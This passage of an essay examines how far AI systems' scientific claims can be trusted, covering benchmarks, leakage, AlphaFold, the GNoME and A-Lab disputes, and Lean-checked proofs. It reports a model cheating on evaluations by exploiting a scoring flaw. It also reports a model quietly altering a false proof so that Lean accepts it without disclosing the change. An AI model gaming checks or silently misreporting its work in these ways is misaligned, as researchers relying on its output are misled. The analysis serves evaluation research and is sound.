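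Suppose the studies had supported 80 per cent of the hypotheses. GPT-5 mini would then have labelled as true about 96 per cent of the supported hypotheses and about 84 per cent of the unsupported ones. A verdict of "true" would raise the probability that a study supported the hypothesis only from 80 to 82 per cent. In a field where one hypothesis in ten is true, a model with the same rates would judge only about 24 per cent of all hypotheses correctly.

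Asking each question ten times exposed only some of the errors. GPT-5 mini gave at least one wrong answer on 27.1 per cent of the hypotheses, but on about half of those it was wrong all ten times.

### Rediscovering findings the system hasn't read

A rediscovery test gives a system the data behind a finding and compares the system's conclusion with the researchers'. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes three such tests of Kosmos, Edison Scientific's system for analysing datasets. The system works for up to 12 hours, writing code, reading papers and proposing hypotheses.

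The first test used metabolomics data, which record the amounts of many small molecules in a sample. Researchers had activated neurons that control body temperature in mice and found that mice allowed to cool afterwards suffered less brain injury. Their study was unpublished when Kosmos received the data. Kosmos reached the researchers' main conclusion, that the cooled brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Nine of its top fifteen metabolites were on the researchers' list, and its estimates of how much the top fifteen had changed were almost identical to theirs (R² = 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit).

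That agreement is limited evidence of reliability because both analyses started from the same measurements. The researchers also gave Kosmos the objective of identifying metabolic changes that might explain why cooling protects the brain. The test shows that Kosmos could reach the experts' answer when given good data and a good question, so rediscovery tests what Goldman calls conditional reliability. It doesn't show that Kosmos would have thought of the experiment or noticed bad data. If somebody had swapped the labels on two groups of mice, Kosmos and the researchers could have reached the same wrong answer.

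In the second test, Kosmos received measurements that researchers took while making solar cells. It identified humidity during the heating stage as the most important factor, as the researchers had. It also found that the cells' current fell as the amount of solvent vapour rose, a relationship they hadn't reported but later confirmed.

The third test used data on nerve cells from five species. The original paper had been online since February 2025, so the models inside Kosmos might have been trained on it. Mitchener and colleagues repeated the run with models whose training data ended before that date, and Kosmos again reproduced the two main statistical patterns. In the first run, however, it wrongly rejected the idea that the species shared a common distribution, and its estimates of the number of connections per cell correlated only moderately with the published ones (r = 0.46).

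Three successful rediscoveries don't give a success rate unless we know how many runs the researchers tried. Mitchener and colleagues say that the results of early runs on the metabolomics data and two other datasets depended on how people had prepared the data. They also warn that separate runs may not make the same discoveries. A stricter test would fix the datasets and the number of runs in advance, and count every run.

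### Predicting experiments

If a system predicts the result of an experiment that nobody has run, it can't have read the answer. But running new experiments is slow, so researchers more often use finished ones and hide the outcomes from the system. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks built from recent papers and 16 from unpublished laboratory work. One task was to rank 13 additives by how much product a chemical reaction gave with each. The system could search the web and run calculations for up to eight hours. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings average 0.

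Tu and colleagues tested 12 models, one of them at two levels of effort. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score on the published experiments, 0.478, but that score covers only 44 of the 100 tasks because of safety refusals. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.431 on all 100. If a missing or invalid answer counts as −1, the worst possible score, Opus 5.5 falls to −0.329, which is the score a laboratory would get by relying on it for every task.

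Twelve of the 13 configurations did significantly better than chance on the unpublished experiments. These results are the closest to real forecasts, but the task designers already knew the outcomes and could have chosen unusual cases. A true forecast is made before the answer exists, as in the blind trials of protein-structure prediction.

Scores differed widely between very similar questions, which the averages did not show. One series consisted of solutions of the same lithium salt in different solvents. All 13 configurations ranked the solutions almost perfectly by electrical conductivity, scoring between 0.89 and 0.95. When they ranked the same solutions by electrochemical window (the range of voltages a solution can withstand), they scored between −0.55 and 0.07. Anyone who trusted a system on electrochemical window because of its record on conductivity would have done no better than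 guessing.

The systems' rankings also correlated more strongly with one another than with the measurements (0.52 versus 0.33 on average). Tu and colleagues attribute this to shared assumptions, such as the expectation that an outcome rises or falls steadily with some simple property. Agreement among these systems therefore adds little support to a prediction.

A system with mediocre predictions could still be useful if its confidence indicated which ones to trust. But *SciPredict* (2026) found that models predicted experimental outcomes with about 20 per cent accuracy regardless of their confidence, so keeping only the confident predictions wouldn't improve accuracy. Human experts' accuracy, by contrast, rose from about 5 to about 80 per cent as they judged the outcomes more predictable.

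### Leaks, wrong answer keys and cheating

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the model had found solutions in existing papers unknown to Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of these problems. Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". Finding forgotten papers is useful, but it is poor evidence that a system can solve an unsolved problem.

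Leakage, where a system has already seen some of the answers, inflates its test score. A system that can solve half of a test's questions but has seen the answers to 30 per cent of them may score 65 per cent. First Proof's contributors agreed not to discuss their problems with AI systems except through services that kept no data. Tu and colleagues removed identifying details from their tasks and told systems to stop if they came across the source study. Runs in which a system had come across identifying details didn't score detectably higher than the others. Unpublished experiments are still the better safeguard, because nobody can search for their results.

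The answer key can also be wrong. In June 2026 the research institute Epoch AI published a corrected version of its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, that addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, choosing ones that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4 per cent of those it audited had tests that reject correct solutions. These flawed problems make up at least 16 per cent of the whole benchmark.

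If 5 per cent of an answer key is wrong, a system that is always right will score 95 per cent. A system that scores higher must have reproduced some of the key's mistakes, perhaps because it had seen the key. Such mistakes are a particular danger in a new domain, where few people can recognise them. A key can also be wrong in subtler ways. Cicek and colleagues counted a hypothesis as false if the study didn't support it, but they acknowledge that a study can miss a real effect.

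A system can also pass a test without doing the work the test is supposed to measure. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found in June 2026 that its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored the model's cheating. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 tasks honestly and another 20 by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Its success rate is 60 per cent if the evaluators count the cheating as success, 40 per cent if they count it as failure, and 50 per cent if they leave those 20 tasks out. Counting it as failure is best for judging whether to trust the system's work, since a scientist gains nothing from an answer that only satisfies the scoring program. But evaluators first have to notice the cheating, which may require reading the logs of successful runs as well as failed ones.

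### From solved questions to open ones

A test can avoid all these faults and still mislead about open questions. Someone has already answered every question on it, so each was clear enough to answer and existing methods were good enough to answer it. The answer may also lie close to published work. One First Proof problem resembled a problem its author had solved in an earlier paper, and three systems solved it by adapting the old proof. The questions scientists most want answered may have no such precedent.

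OpenAI's release of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in October 2026 gives some idea of how success rates differ between open problems and problems with known answers. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and claimed results on 372, or about 9 per cent. OpenAI described 63 per cent of those results as full solutions, which is about 6 per cent of the problems posed. GPT-6 Astra solved 70 per cent of First Proof's third set, whose answers were already known. The models and problems were different, so the gap between 6 and 70 per cent can't be attributed solely to whether the answers were known. Open problems also vary a great deal, and the paper mentions a success rate of 45 per cent from an earlier OpenAI announcement.

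A low success rate doesn't in itself make a system unreliable, because leaving a problem unsolved isn't a false claim. But it can make the claims the system does submit less trustworthy. Suppose a system is tested on 100 problems whose solutions are already known, and it submits correct proofs for 70 and false proofs for 5, so 93 per cent of its proofs are correct. If it then submits correct proofs for only 6 of 100 open problems, and again submits 5 false ones, only about 55 per cent are correct. The system submits false proofs at the same rate per problem in both cases, but someone who relied on the test result would greatly overestimate how likely its proofs of open problems are to be correct.

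Test questions may also be harder than the ordinary questions of a working laboratory, so a system might do better there than on the test. First Proof's second set excluded problems that models could already solve, and Tu and colleagues chose most of their public tasks partly for difficulty, which they judged mainly by GPT-6 Astra's scores.

There is little direct evidence on whether success in one scientific field carries over to another. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) used 11,488 pairs of research ideas to test whether models could learn to predict which idea in a pair would do better on a benchmark. After training, small models did better than much larger ones, and some of this skill carried over to benchmarks outside language processing, the models' original field. That is encouraging, but predicting benchmark scores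 in a neighbouring field of computing is a much smaller step than going from chemistry to virology.

A record in chemistry, materials science, biology or medicine does not establish reliability in the other three fields, even though Tu and colleagues detected no difference in average difficulty among the four. Average scores on individual tasks ranged from −0.163 to 0.698, and the two questions about lithium solutions belonged to the same field.

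Testing a system on open questions avoids assuming that they resemble solved ones. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) evaluates language models on a random sample of conjectures proposed by human mathematicians, which keeps a few impressive successes from being taken as typical. There is no answer key, so someone has to check each proposed proof. A laboratory could do the same on a smaller scale by listing the questions it wants to ask, drawing 20 at random, and recording the system's answers before running the experiments that would settle those questions.

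## Laboratory and field tests of AI predictions

Since 1994 structural biologists have tested predictions of protein shapes made before the experimental answers were public. Every two years, organisers of the CASP competition collect the sequences of proteins whose shapes experimenters have just worked out, or soon will, but haven't published. Teams submit predicted shapes, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental ones. Because the organisers choose the proteins, a team can't build its record from cases that suit its method.

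### AlphaFold and its confidence scores

AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's entry in the 2020 CASP contest, had a median error of 0.96 ångströms in the position of a protein's backbone, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.) But each CASP covers only about a hundred proteins, all of which experimenters chose to study and managed to solve. DeepMind later published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and a low median error on the CASP proteins doesn't show which of those predictions to trust.

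AlphaFold therefore gives every amino acid in the chain (residue) a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. A separate part of the network produces the score, and Rathkopf explains that DeepMind trained this part on solved structures to estimate the error in the predicted distances between atoms. For a new protein, the score depends only on the network's internal state. If a protein has 300 residues that score above 90 and a tail of 100 that score below 50, a biologist can work with the first part and ignore the tail, which she couldn't do with a single accuracy figure for the whole system.

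In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) compared AlphaFold's predicted protein structures with experimental maps of where the electrons in a crystal lie. These maps are closer to the raw evidence than published structures, which are interpretations of them. Many predictions matched the maps closely, but some differed even where AlphaFold's confidence score was very high. In some, a whole section of the protein was turned relative to the rest, and in others individual side chains pointed the wrong way. Errors in the parts predicted with the most confidence were typically about twice as large as those in good experimental structures, and about one in ten of these parts had a substantial error.

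That error rate matters to a chemist designing a drug to fit a pocket lined by ten residues. If errors in high-scoring residues were independent, all ten would be free of substantial error only about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Errors tend to cluster, so the true figure is probably higher, but she still needs an experiment. The score rates only each residue's immediate surroundings, so two halves of a protein can both score above 90 even if their relative position is wrong. AlphaFold has a separate score for relative position.

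Crystallographers also test predictions by using them. An X-ray experiment records the strength of the scattered rays but loses their phases, which are needed to calculate a map of electron density. Researchers can recover the phases by starting from a model that closely resembles the real structure. *AlphaFold two years on* reports that AlphaFold's predictions have worked as starting models even where every model based on known structures had failed. The main crystallography programs convert pLDDT into an estimate of uncertainty for each part of the model. A badly wrong model usually doesn't produce usable phases, so a success is some evidence for the prediction, though it isn't fully independent because phases taken from a model bias the map towards that model.

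AlphaFold 3 sometimes invents folds in parts of a protein that have no fixed shape, because it generates structures by gradually removing noise, as many image generators do. Its developers reduced the problem by training it partly on predictions from an earlier version, which draws those parts as loose loops. The invented folds may mislead someone who looks only at the picture, but they usually get very low confidence scores, so they aren't what Rathkopf calls corrosive as long as people read the scores.

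AlphaFold 2's confidence score is harder to interpret for stretches of a protein that take on a fixed shape only when they bind to another molecule. Some of these stretches get high scores, but the predicted shape may be right for the bound protein and wrong for the protein on its own. The score doesn't indicate which form the prediction matches.

### Scoring forecasts against the weather

Weather forecasts can be checked against new observations every day. GenCast forecasts up to 15 days ahead in 12-hour steps, and forecasters can score each step as soon as its time arrives. For the first test, its developers trained it on weather up to 2018 and had it forecast 2019. It beat the leading European system on about 97 per cent of 1,320 combinations of quantity, altitude and forecast period. The training data didn't include 2019, but developers can still compare many versions of a model on the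 same past year and publish the best, which only live forecasts rule out completely.

Daily scores let forecasters notice within weeks if a model gets worse, and compare its accuracy by season, region and type of weather. No comparable record exists for AlphaFold. But GenCast's scores contain less information than the same number of independent scores would, because errors are similar from one day to the next and between neighbouring places. Severe floods are so rare that years of scoring include only a few. Rathkopf notes that forecasting rare events requires a very large number of simulated outcomes, which take a lot of computing to produce with traditional methods. GenCast needs less computing to produce them, but forecasters still have to wait for real floods to check its forecasts.

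ERA5, the record of past weather that GenCast learned from and is checked against, combines measurements with physics-based simulation. In regions with few instruments, comparing a forecast with ERA5 partly means comparing one model with another. Forecasters can avoid this by also checking forecasts against measurements from individual weather stations.

### The dispute over GNoME's crystals

Predicted materials take much longer to check because somebody has to make each one. In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its system GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, about 380,000 of which it considered stable. A crystal is stable in this sense, or "on the convex hull", if calculations for absolute zero show that no mixture of other known substances with the same overall composition has lower energy. Axios' *An AI boost for developing new materials* (2023) reported DeepMind's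 claim that GNoME had learned from crystals of up to four elements and could discover materials with five or six.

The developers also counted 736 stable structures that other scientists had made independently. This is good evidence that some predictions are right, but it doesn't give a success rate, because nobody counted the failed attempts to make the others.

A claim to have discovered a crystal can contain an error of prediction, identification or novelty. An error of prediction means the compound doesn't form, or forms with a different structure from the one predicted. An error of identification means the laboratory made something else and misread the measurements. An error of novelty means the laboratory made what it claims, but someone had already reported it.

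Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, examined GNoME's list mainly for novelty. They drew ten entries at random from the 384,870 stable ones and traced all ten to known structures, usually more symmetrical versions of the predictions. By the formula for a record without failures, this result supports the claim that at least 74 per cent of the list could also be traced to known structures. They also found that about 42,000 entries, or 11 per cent, contain highly radioactive elements and so are unlikely to be useful.

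The extra structures come largely from how the calculations treat similar atoms. One entry contains terbium and samarium, which are nearly the same size and carry the same charge. The calculation assumes absolute zero and assigns each element its own positions in the crystal, which makes the structure appear new. At the temperatures where chemists make such compounds, the two elements almost certainly mix at random, and the structure then matches one already known for a lanthanum compound. The symmetry of the predictions suggests that this is common. The four most frequent symmetry groups in GNoME's list, which cover about a third of the entries, all lack a centre of symmetry, whereas only one of the 24 most frequent groups among known crystals lacks one.

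Cheetham and Seshadri made no crystals, so their argument about mixing is based on chemical experience. They also considered the proposed compositions credible and the general approach sound. DeepMind told the news site 404 Media in 2024 that it stood by its paper, and pointed to the hundreds of predicted materials that scientists had made. Those materials are evidence that the method can make correct predictions, but they don't show how many of the 380,000 predicted materials are new in any interesting sense.

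### What the A-Lab made

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley, announced results on the same day as GNoME. Its targets came from an older database, the Materials Project, and the researchers checked them against DeepMind's data. For 17 days, robots mixed and heated powders and took X-ray patterns of the products, and software determined whether each product was the target. The original paper claimed 41 new compounds from 58 targets.

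In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues reanalysed these products and two more that the A-Lab had made with human help, and concluded that none was new. They found problems in 35 of the 36 samples that the A-Lab had classed as full successes, and some had several.

| Problem | Samples out of 36 | Type of error |
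|---|---|---|
| The proposed structure fits the X-ray pattern very badly | 18 | Identification |
| The researchers fitted a different structure from the predicted one | 8 | Prediction, hidden by the change |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered as predicted, and chemists already knew a disordered version | 24 | Identification, and usually novelty |
| The compound is correctly identified but already reported | 3 | Novelty |

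One target was an oxide with three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom, with each element in its own positions. That ordering should produce an extra peak in the X-ray pattern, but the peak was missing. The spacing between the atoms also matched that expected from a random three-to-one mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, a kind of mixture chemists have studied for years. Five other products appeared to be related to Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used.

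For this reanalysis, Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the original measurements from published graphs, and they don't claim that their fits are definitive. X-rays also barely distinguish tin from antimony, so for some of the pigments the pattern couldn't have shown the predicted ordering even if it had been there. In those cases, they reasonably argue that a known compound is the simpler explanation, but this doesn't show that the new one is absent.

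The A-Lab's developers, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, replied in *Author Correction* that they had meant the materials were new to their prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 reported successes from 57 targets. After reanalysing the patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of the 40 and judged four inconclusive. These 36 aren't the same set as the 36 in the table. Reviewers also assessed this reanalysis. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) treats the corrected record as support for automated synthesis, but limits the claims of identity and novelty to what the correction allows.

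The totals of 36 and zero measure different things. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, explain that the developers count a partly disordered version of a target as a success. Leeman and colleagues count only materials that are new to science. The developers no longer claim that the materials were new, which was the claim that made the A-Lab famous. Disagreement remains about how much disorder a product can have and still be the compound that the database predicted.

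Di Gianluca and colleagues then ran their own test with a strict definition of success. They tried to make 34 predicted three-element compounds, taken from three databases, by melting the elements together in an electric arc. Only eight formed the predicted structure or another ordered one at the same composition. Of these eight, three had already been reported, three were entirely new, one had a composition that chemists had listed in 1974 without a structure, and one had a structure known from a similar compound. Ten other targets formed disordered versions, and the remaining 16 gave other products or patterns that nobody could identify. Eight out of 34 is compatible with a long-run success rate of about 11 to 41 per cent.

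The databases were also unreliable about novelty. The Materials Project labelled one of the eight compounds "theoretical" although another database contained an experimental record of it. The researchers found the papers on the three known compounds only when they searched more thoroughly after choosing their targets. For 14 of the 31 targets that appeared in more than one database, the databases disagreed about whether the compound was stable. A user could have discovered these conflicts without making any of the compounds.

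Success rates varied widely between types of compound. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe a study by Gautier and colleagues, who tried to make 16 predicted compounds from one well-understood chemical family and succeeded with 15. Narayan and colleagues used a similar approach for sulfides and selenides and made none of the 15 compounds they attempted. The pooled success rate of 48 per cent would badly mislead anyone working on either type.

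Filtering targets by three criteria might raise the success rate. Eleven of the 34 targets had a low predicted chance of disorder, lay below the hull, and had a structure that a further calculation found to be stable against atomic vibrations. Eight of these 11 formed, and none of the other 23 did. But the researchers found this combination by looking at the same 34 results, so it will probably do less well on new targets.

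### Laboratory tests of hypotheses from language models

Systems based on language models can propose far more hypotheses than a laboratory can test, so their track record depends heavily on who chooses which ones to test. Three cases show how much this selection can vary.

| System and problem | Proposed | Tested | Confirmed | Who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI co-scientist, liver scarring | 3 drug targets | 3 | 2, in laboratory-grown liver tissue | The system, with a scientist adding 2 of his own |
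| FutureHouse's Robin, an eye disease | 30 drugs in the first round | 10 in the first round, more in a second | Ripasudil, in cultured cells | Robin ranked the drugs, and scientists selected from them |
| Anthropic's Claude, viral enzymes | 20 genes from more than 200,000 | 1 reported | The repeats produce short RNAs | Agents chose the leads |

The AI co-scientist is a group of agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford, used it in 2025 to look for drugs against liver fibrosis, the scarring of the liver. Drugs aimed at two of its three suggested targets reduced scarring in his tissue model, while neither of the two candidates he picked himself did. Including his own choices made this a better test than most, because it provided a baseline for comparison. But if only two of the five candidates could work, a random choice of three would include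 both 30 per cent of the time.

The result was also less novel than it first appeared. Steven O'Reilly, of the biotechnology company Alcyomics, told *New Scientist* that the drugs were already well established in the laboratory as treatments for scarring. The suggestions may still have been correct and useful, but they are weaker evidence that the system can find something experts don't know.

Robin, an AI system from the non-profit FutureHouse, looked for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It proposed helping the cells behind the retina to clear away waste, and suggested drugs that might do so. People carried out the experiments, and Robin analysed the data and proposed the next round. The best result came from ripasudil, a drug already approved in Japan for glaucoma, which increased waste clearance in cultured cells. A clinical trial is needed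 to test whether it also helps patients.

In Anthropic's enzyme search, the agents picked out 3,500 enzymes before narrowing these to 20, according to Scripps News. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic said its researchers contributed only the initial instructions and the laboratory work. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) notes that the company didn't publish the exact prompts. Without them, nobody outside the company can tell how much the instructions influenced which enzymes the agents chose.

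Choosing the most striking of 20 candidates makes an accidental pattern more likely. If each had a 5 per cent chance of looking remarkable by accident, the chance that at least one would is 64 per cent. The laboratory test largely avoids this problem because it produced new data after the choice. But testing one candidate provides almost no information about how many of the other 19 would have been confirmed.

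Mestre and his colleagues at the University of Copenhagen say they had studied these enzymes for four years and found the array of repeats and its associated protein more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. Mestre is concerned that Anthropic trained later models on the findings his group had shared with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. The Irish Times quotes Anthropic's reply that it doesn't train Claude on user transcripts and that its biologists can't see them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* adds that Anthropic acknowledges earlier research on the enzyme itself and claims to have discovered only the pattern beside it.

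If Anthropic's reply is right, two groups found the same pattern independently. That makes the pattern more likely to matter biologically, but it weakens Anthropic's claim to priority. If Claude had already learned of the Copenhagen findings, the agreement would not be additional evidence. Publishing the prompts and the agents' logs would help outsiders judge how the search arrived at this gene, although they couldn't determine from the logs everything the model learned in training.

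### When the test is as unproven as the claim

All these tests assume that the experiment works. In *Changing Order* (1985), the sociologist Harry Collins argued that nobody can be sure of this in new areas of research. His main example was the physicist Joseph Weber, who announced in 1969 that he had detected gravitational waves with large aluminium bars. Other laboratories built detectors and found nothing. To know whether a detector was good, physicists needed to know whether there were waves for it to find, but they needed a good detector to know that. Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress. He thought scientists escape it partly by social means, such as judgements about whose work to trust.

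The A-Lab had a similar problem. It relied on software to determine whether its robots had made a new compound, but nobody had established that the software could identify the disordered compounds that often form instead. A failed experiment can also be ambiguous. If arc melting doesn't produce a predicted crystal, the prediction may be wrong, or the crystal may need slower cooling. Di Gianluca and colleagues kept two disordered samples at 1,000 °C for a week and still couldn't tell whether the predicted order was impossible or just slow to develop.

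The philosopher Allan Franklin replied to Collins that experimenters can calibrate an instrument on something they already understand. Weber's critics fed pulses of known energy into their detectors and picked them up. Weber's preferred way of analysing data was worse at finding these pulses. Collins objected that a pulse might not resemble a real gravitational wave, so calibration assumes part of what is in dispute. That is true, but the critics also analysed their own data by Weber's method and still found nothing. Weber had also reported signals that reached his detector and another laboratory's at the same moment, but the two sets of data turned out to use different time zones, and the signals were more than four hours apart.

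Ian Hacking replied by pointing to agreement between instruments. Biologists saw small dense bodies in blood platelets with an electron microscope, then saw them in the same places with a fluorescence microscope. The two instruments use different physical processes, so the same false image in both would be an extraordinary coincidence. Hacking also described tiny grids that people draw at ordinary size and shrink by a known process. When a microscope shows the grid they drew, with its labels in the right places, they have good reason to trust its images of things they didn't make.

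Researchers can check a test of an AI prediction by trying it on known cases or by using a second instrument. The A-Lab's developers could have given their software X-ray patterns from known compounds, some disordered and some ordered, and counted how often it reported a new compound. Another instrument can sometimes settle what X-rays can't. Three of Di Gianluca and colleagues' samples remained ambiguous, two of them because X-rays hardly distinguish iron from cobalt. Neutrons scatter very differently from the two metals, so a neutron experiment could show whether the metals are ordered. The researchers used Claude to run some of their analysis, but they had first identified the products by hand, so they could compare its results with their own.

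Calibration is harder when a field has few established results. A laboratory could check Robin's cell test by seeing whether drugs that help patients also increase waste clearance, but doctors have very few drugs that slow this disease. Anthropic's enzyme system poses a similar problem. Researchers can show that a gene-editing test works by first running it on CRISPR. If the viral system then edited DNA in the same test, that would be strong evidence for Amodei's suspicion. If it didn't, the system might have some other function, or it might need a component that nobody has identified yet.

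## Proofs checked by computer

A laboratory test in a new field can be as doubtful as the prediction it tests. In mathematics, computer-checked proofs largely avoid this problem. If someone writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program can verify every step. The same program can check proofs about prime numbers and about fluids, because the rules of logic are the same in a new branch of mathematics as in an old one.

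### How Lean checks a proof

Leonardo de Moura started Lean in 2013, when he was working on ways to prove that software has no bugs. Mathematicians adopted it and built Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and proved theorems. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* explains that Lean works in two stages. A large program called the elaborator translates what a person or an AI system has written into a much simpler language. A small program called the kernel then checks each step of the translation and rejects the result if any step fails, so a mistake in the elaborator's translation of a proof does no harm.

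In the kernel's language, a proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The kernel checks that each function receives the kind of input it needs, much as other programming tools reject code that multiplies a number by a word. In a talk, de Moura used the theorem that the square of an odd number is odd as an example. A number *n* is odd if *n* = 2*k* + 1 for some whole number *k*. The proof has to supply a whole number *m* and show that *n*² = 2*m* + 1. The correct *m* is 2*k*² + 2*k*, because (2*k* + 1)² = 4*k*² + 4*k* + 1. If a language model supplied 2*k*² + *k* instead, the two sides would differ by 2*k* and the proof would fail, however persuasive the model's explanation was.

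Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. It allows mathematicians to accept a theorem from a generator with no track record, because only the checker needs to be reliable. Suppose that only one in 10,000 of a model's proofs is valid, and that a checker passes every valid proof and one in ten million invalid proofs. By the formula for accepted claims, 99.9 per cent of the proofs that pass are valid. If the checker instead passed 5 per cent of invalid proofs, only 0.2 per cent of the proofs that passed would be valid.

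Using Lean to check a language model's proof is less circular than it may seem because, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out, the two programs are very different. A language model is statistical, while Lean's kernel applies fixed rules and doesn't share the model's tendency to accept wrong steps that look plausible.

Until recently, formal proofs took too long to write for computer checking to matter much. In Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, the mathematician Floris van Doorn estimates that formalising a one-page textbook proof takes days or even weeks. AI systems have now made this so much faster that *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model instructions for verifying their own papers.

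### What users still have to trust

In the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London proposes four questions to ask when someone says Lean has checked a theorem. Is the formal statement the right one? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Does it pass only by exploiting a flaw in Lean?

Buzzard mentions a recent soundness bug, the kind of flaw that can let a proof checker's kernel accept a proof of something false. Programmers guard against such bugs by writing separate kernels in different programming languages, since two teams are unlikely to make the same mistake.

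Other flaws lie outside the kernel. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits describes one it found with help from GPT-5.6. If a program requested one byte of a text from an extremely distant position, Lean's logical definition gave an empty text, but its compiled code gave the whole text. Combining the two results "proves" that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction. The company used the flaw to produce a very short, invalid proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that still received the check marks that normally indicate success.

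Listing the proof's axioms, the assumptions it takes without proof, exposed the trick. Ordinary Lean proofs use at most three standard axioms. One treats equivalent statements as equal, one allows choices from collections without a rule for choosing, and one governs how Lean groups objects that count as the same. The false proof also used a fourth, which assumes that the compiled code's answer is correct. Lean's developers fixed the bug within five days.

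If developers reward a model for producing code that compiles, it may find loopholes that no mathematician would stumble on. A kernel's record on honest human proofs therefore doesn't fully establish how reliable it is on AI-generated ones, so it makes sense to check each proof with several kernels and inspect the axioms it uses.

Wrong definitions and statements are harder to catch, because the proof may still be valid. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone mistakenly formalised it for even numbers that are greater than 2 *and less than 2*, the proof would be trivial, because there are no such numbers, and the kernel would accept it. Someone who knows the subject has to read the formal statement and every definition it depends on, and judge whether they express the intended problem. This usually means reading a few pages instead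 of the whole proof.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. For about 90 years, mathematicians didn't know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach unlimited speed within a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars.

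OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, announced a proof found by about 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model, about 88 hours after the company launched the first agents. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and verify a version in Lean. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, told Superinteressante in *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that the proof had also passed checkers built by members of the Lean community. They could check it without knowing the model's record in fluid dynamics or trusting OpenAI.

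The proof must also answer the right question. The official problem lists four statements, and proving any one of them solves it. Under statements A and B, the fluid always stays smooth, while under C and D it can break down. OpenAI claims to have proved C and D. Its proof starts with a fluid at rest and applies a smooth external force, which the official wording of C allows. A formal statement that didn't require the force to be smooth would be far easier to prove, because the force could then be infinitely strong.

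Superinteressante reports that mathematicians are still debating whether the result answers the original question. A proof checker can't settle that debate. Mathematicians can compare the formal statement with the official one, but some may have cared more about a fluid with no force acting on it. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize.

### When the code and the paper differ

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean code does not verify the argument in the accompanying conventional paper. Readers could easily assume that it does, because OpenAI published the two together.

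In one test, researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true theorem, that the polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because at *x* = 0 that product is −1 and the polynomial is 1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without mentioning the change, and produced a valid proof. Anyone who took the Lean proof as confirmation of the written one would have accepted a false argument.

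A Lean proof can differ from the written proof it is based on, because an AI system can keep revising its code until Lean accepts it, and Lean has no access to the written proof. If the written proof contains an error, the system can succeed only by departing from that proof.

Lemma 8.6 of the Navier–Stokes paper shows a similar departure. It concerns a function *F* on a torus, which is a square with its opposite edges joined, and an operation *N* that gives a function's rate of change in one fixed direction. Reversing *N* recovers a function from its rate of change. The lemma limits how large the derivatives of the recovered function, *N*⁻¹*F*, can be. Write ‖*F*‖ᵣ for the largest size reached by *F* and its derivatives up to order *r*. The two versions are:

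| Source | Bound | Derivatives of *F* needed when *m* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Written paper | ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *C* ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₄ | Up to the sixth |
| Lean code | ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *K* ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₅ | Up to the seventh |

*C* and *K* are constants that may depend on *m* but not on *F*.

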